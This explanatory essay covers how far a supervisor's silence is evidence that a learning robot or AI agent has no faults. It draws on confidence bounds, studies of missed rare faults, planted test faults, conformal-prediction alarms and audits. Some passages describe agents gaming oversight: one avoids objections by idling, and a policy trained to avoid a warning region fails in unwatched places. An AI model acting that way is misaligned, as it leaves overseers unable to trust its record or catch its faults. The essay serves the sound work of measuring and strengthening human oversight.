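If an observer watches 300 runs without objecting, the 95% upper confidence bound on the objection rate is 0.99%. At any higher rate, at least 95% of 300-run trials would include an objection. A single objection in the 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without an objection, or 300 hours of watching at six minutes a run.

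This is a bound on the supervisor's objections, but the company cares about faults. If she reports every kind of fault equally often, dividing the bound by the share of faults she reports gives a bound on faults.

| Share of faults she reports | Upper bound on the fault rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 1.7% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 19.9% |

The robot began with faults on 20% of its runs. If its supervisor reports only 5% of those faults, 300 runs without a report are barely enough to show that it has improved at all.

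The calculation also assumes that the policy stays the same. An agent that treats silence as approval keeps changing during a quiet period, so someone has to freeze the policy before counting and restart the count after every update. The count also has to restart when the setting changes. Runs from the summer holidays don't give a bound for the first week of term, when the sidewalk is full of students.

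The runs must also be independent. Suppose the robot does 60 runs a day for five days, and rain on the camera makes a whole day's runs go wrong. The 300 quiet runs then count as only five quiet days, and up to 45% of days could still be bad. The company also cannot pick out the best stretch of a longer record, because a robot with an objection rate of 1.5% will eventually produce 300 quiet runs in a row, after about 6,100 runs on average.

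Finally, the bound is an average over whatever the robot did. If it crossed the lawn on only three of the 300 runs, the bound for lawn runs alone is 63%.

### How often people miss rare faults

The share of faults a supervisor reports is hard to know, and it may fall as the robot improves. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search X-rays for tumours or luggage for weapons. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% or more just because the targets became rare. The observers could still tell targets from harmless items about as well as before, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a target. Radiologists and airport security officers show the same pattern as novices. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* reports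 that people also miss more road hazards when they are rare, even highly dangerous ones.

Suppose the delivery supervisor catches 90% of faults while they are common but only 60% once they are rare. When the robot's fault rate falls from 20% to 1%, her objections fall from 18 per 100 runs to 0.6. Objections have fallen by a factor of 30 but faults by only a factor of 20, so the objection rate overstates the improvement.

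Her standards could also shift the other way. In some experiments reviewed by Caruso and colleagues, people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As clear examples of one category became rare, they started to include milder ones. Similarly, a supervisor who no longer sees the robot cross the lawn might begin to object when one wheel touches the edge of the grass, and the objection rate would then understate the robot's progress. The direction of the shift seems to depend on feedback. In several studies, people became reluctant to report rare targets mainly when someone told them after each answer whether it was correct. Supervisors with a stop button seldom get such feedback, so the 30–40% figure may be too pessimistic for them.

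A supervisor's other tasks also affect how well they notice failures. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had been consistently reliable or consistently unreliable noticed its failures much less often than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very well. If a supervisor is also doing other work, such as answering email, a run without negative feedback is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned enough.

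The closest evidence on AI agents comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to oversee a coding agent. In a third of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in a third it failed a visible check, and in a third it contained a defect that the check didn't catch. Although the instructions warned that the check covered only basic functionality, people missed 43 of the 71 defects it didn't catch (61%). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 cases, so asking supervisors whether they were sure wouldn't have helped much. Time spent was a better clue, since people averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

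Participants missed these defects because they were hard to see without reading the code closely, not because they were rare. A visible failure may have briefly made people more careful. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. However, the second group included just six people, and across all orders the catch rate was almost the same before a visible failure (39%) as after it (40%). Seeing their own results may have helped more. After the first round, participants learned how their solutions had done, and their catch rate rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could account for some of that.

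Better displays don't necessarily help people judge an agent more accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking a computer-use agent missed small but important errors. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Planting known faults

The company can estimate the supervisor's catch rate by mixing recordings of known faults into what she watches. Many countries require a similar test at airports, where a system inserts fake guns and explosives into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

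Suppose she catches 30 of 50 planted faults. Her catch rate looks like 60%, but with so few trials it could plausibly be as low as 45%. If it were exactly 60%, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate after 300 quiet runs would be 1.7%. Allowing for uncertainty in the catch rate raises that bound to 2.7%.

Planted faults can also help people notice real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in only 10% of the real displays. Adding 50 displays with known targets, and telling the students afterwards where the target was, raised the share of real targets they found, while false alarms remained rare. But the benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones, so lawn recordings would do little to help a supervisor notice a knocked-over bicycle.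 The measured catch rate is likewise useful only for faults like the planted ones, and it will be too high if she can tell that a recording is a test.

### Turning past stops into a warning

A bound on the fault rate doesn't show which run is about to go wrong. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, use the supervisor's past stops to build an alarm for that purpose. A person watches the robot, possibly in simulation, and stops any run that becomes unsafe. The program saves the state at each stop. If there are N saved states x₁ to x_N, the score of a new state x is its distance to the nearest one:

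$$s(x) = \min_i\, d(x_i, x)$$

The alarm goes off when the score is at most r, so the warning region is a ball of radius r around every past stop. To choose r, the program finds the distance from each saved state to its nearest neighbour among the other saved states. It sorts these N distances from smallest to largest and sets r to the k-th, where:

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

The brackets mean "round up", and ε is the share of future errors the user is willing to miss.

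This is a form of *conformal prediction*. If the next error comes from the same source as the earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all N + 1 scores. The chance that it is among the k smallest is therefore k/(N + 1), or slightly more if there are ties. Strictly, the program should recalculate the old distances with the new state included, because the new state might be some old state's nearest neighbour. Recalculating could only shorten those distances, so skipping it can make r too large but not too small, and the alarm still catches at least the guaranteed share of errors.

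The table works through the formula for ε = 0.1.

| Stops (N) | (N + 1) × 0.9 | k | Radius r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.1 | 9 | None, because there are only 8 distances |
| 9 | 9.0 | 9 | The largest distance |
| 25 | 23.4 | 24 | The second largest |
| 99 | 90.0 | 90 | The tenth largest |

With 25 stops, the alarm catches at least 24/26, or 92%, of future errors on average. With fewer than nine stops, it has no usable threshold, because the theorem requires ε to be at least 1/(N + 1). The delivery supervisor stops 5 runs in 100 at first, so she needs about 180 runs to collect nine stops. A miss rate of 1% would require 99 stops, or about 2,000 runs, all with the same policy.

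A region built from nine stops is also crude. If eight of them lie within a metre of another stop and the ninth is 4 metres from its nearest neighbour, r is 4 metres, so that one isolated stop enlarges the balls around all the others.

### What the alarm guarantees

The guarantee holds on average over repeated collections of data, so an alarm based on a particular set of 25 stops might catch somewhat more or less than 90% of errors.

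The proof also covers only whether the alarm sounds, not how early. An alarm counts as successful even if it sounds at the moment the person would have pressed stop. Feldman and colleagues suggest stopping runs before the danger is immediate, or marking a state several steps before the failure, so that the region includes some advance warning.

The alarm is trained to imitate the supervisor, including her blind spots. If she misses faults at random, there is less training data, but the alarm should still catch most of the faults she misses because they resemble the ones she catches. But if she never notices damage along the canal, the alarm may miss all of that damage too.

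The theorem does not limit false alarms. The miss rate means little on its own, because an alarm that always sounds misses no faults. The theorem holds for any measure of distance, but a bad measure causes more false alarms. Feldman and colleagues reduce false alarms by also using states from safe runs. Their score is then the distance to the nearest unsafe state minus the distance to the nearest safe one.

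In simulated quadcopter flights around hidden obstacles, this score caused fewer false alarms than using only safe or only unsafe states. It did about as well as a random forest (a standard classifier) adjusted for the shortage of unsafe examples, and better than the other classifiers tested. The comparison used 25 crashes each time, about as many as a patient supervisor might provide.

They also tested the alarm on a *visuomotor* policy, which flies a quadcopter from camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. A program reduced each small image to 400 numbers to measure the distance between images. Over 20 random splits of the data, the team fitted the alarm to 30 stopped flights and 100 safe ones, then tested it on the rest. The alarm's average miss rate stayed below ε for all four ways of reducing the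 images. Two simple statistical methods gave fewer false alarms than CLIP, a large pretrained image model, or a neural network trained on the same small dataset. Each test set had only 15 unsafe flights, and the same person labelled the training and test flights, so the result shows that the alarm can reproduce one person's judgement. Another supervisor might stop different flights, and if two people's regions don't cover each other's stops, Feldman and colleagues recommend keeping both regions and sounding the alarm for either.

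### Why an improved policy loses the guarantee

Training the robot to stay out of the warning region breaks the guarantee. The saved states are a sample of the errors made by the policy that the supervisor watched. If a new policy never enters the region, any errors it makes will be outside it, where the alarm does not sound. For example, a delivery robot that learns to avoid the lawn this way might cut through a flower bed it had never tried before.

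Feldman and colleagues saw this happen in simulation. The original quadcopter policy crashed in 52% of flights. When they made it avoid the region, it still crashed in 32%, mostly near the corners of the obstacles.

Their alternative keeps the original policy and checks its planned path. If the path enters the region, a backup controller steers towards the nearest recorded safe flight, then hands back control once the danger has passed. The robot behaves as before until an alarm, so the alarm remains calibrated up to that point, but the guarantee doesn't cover what the backup controller does next. If every alarm led to safety, the crash rate would be at most ε times the original rate, or about 5% (0.1 × 52%). The actual rate was 14% in a sample of 50 flights. In a larger comparison with several values of ε, the crash rate was close to the predicted one, but this is an observation from one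 simulator.

Smaller changes weaken the guarantee by an amount that depends on how much the errors change. Let δ be the *total variation distance* between the old and new distributions of errors, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The chance that the alarm catches a new error is then at least:

$$1-\varepsilon-\frac{N}{N+1}\,(2\delta-\delta^2)$$

At first, a quarter of the delivery robot's faults happen in the street and three quarters on the lawn. If an update raises the street's share to 45% and the faults are otherwise similar, δ is at most 0.2. With 25 stops and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed catch rate, which is a worst case, falls from 90% to 55%. In the quadcopter simulation, changing the mix of two kinds of crash barely affected the miss rate as long as the data included both. When the data included only one kind, the miss rate rose sharply as the other became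 more common.

The team also tested the backup method on a real quadcopter. One researcher watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52 for passing too close to a table or gate, or through a ladder. The team then made 30 real flights, five for each of six combinations of start and goal. The quadcopter flew higher above the table, went around the ladder and no longer got stuck near the gate, though its warning score occasionally crossed the threshold. The flights show that the method can work outside a simulator, but even 30 independent flights without a fault would leave an upper bound of 9.5% on the fault rate, and five repeats of the same route aren't independent.

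### Simulated supervisors

Researchers usually test learning methods with programs in place of human supervisors. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) reasonably justifies this by noting that human feedback is costly and that a study with only a few people can mislead by chance. Its program has separate settings for how often it gives feedback and how often that feedback is random.

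Human labels can work nearly as well as simulated ones. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), human comparisons of robot behaviour ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On one task they worked better, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour a robot that stood upright, which helped it learn. *MENTOR* (2024) reports that human and scripted labels disagreed in 10% to 20% of cases, but the agents learned at similar speeds.

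However, these people were answering questions, whereas a supervisor with a stop button also has to notice that something is wrong, and her lapses are clustered in time. The simulated misses in the RIFT tests were independent from step to step, so most long faults still led to a stop. Someone who is out of the room for 99% of runs catches only about 1% of faults, however long they last. The type of error also matters. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) simulated people who made mistakes or gave too little or too much weight to the later part of a segment. Each of these errors reduced performance.

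A better approach is to check the simulated supervisor against real ones first. Poletti and colleagues did this for stopping times with their 100 volunteers. *TellOnce* (2026) checked a simulated user of a coding agent at 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers, who had corrected the agent at 357 of them and let it continue at the other 433. The test measured whether the simulated user objected at the right moments and for the right reason. The simulated user recovered the researcher's preference at only 67% of the moments that called for a correction. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) similarly compares when real and simulated chatbot users criticise an answer, using 4,000 held-out conversations. For a stop button, the comparison should also include how long the real supervisor's lapses last and which faults she tends to overlook.

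### Four things to measure

A low objection rate can mean that the robot is performing well, that it is not moving, or that nobody is watching it. To tell these apart, the company needs three other measurements. *True task success* is the share of runs that deliver the parcel acceptably, according to evidence other than the supervisor's silence. *Idleness* is the share of time the robot makes no progress. *Unreported faults* are those found in an audit, in which someone randomly selects runs that drew no objection and examines the full record of each.

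| True task success | Objection rate | Unreported faults | Idleness | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Few | Low | The agent has learned enough for these conditions |
| Low | Low | Few | High | It avoids objections by doing nothing |
| Low | Low | Few | Low | It keeps busy without finishing the job, so it needs a task reward or a better prior policy |
| Low | Low | Many | Low | The supervisor misses faults, or they happen where she can't see them |
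| High | High | Few | Low | She objects to acceptable behaviour, perhaps because her standards have changed |
| Low | High | Few | Low | The agent still makes faults, and she reports them |

The audit needs enough runs to be informative. If 60 randomly chosen silent runs contain no faults, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate among silent runs is 4.9%. With 300 fault-free runs, it is 1%. These figures don't depend on how attentive the supervisor was, but they assume that the auditor finds every fault. Auditors can miss faults too, since they are also looking for rare things in long recordings, so it makes sense to plant known faults among their runs as well.

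When an audit finds many unreported faults, their location helps explain why the supervisor didn't report them. If they are spread across the campus like the faults she did report, she probably isn't paying enough attention. If they cluster along the canal, she probably can't see faults there, and the company needs another camera or a different route.
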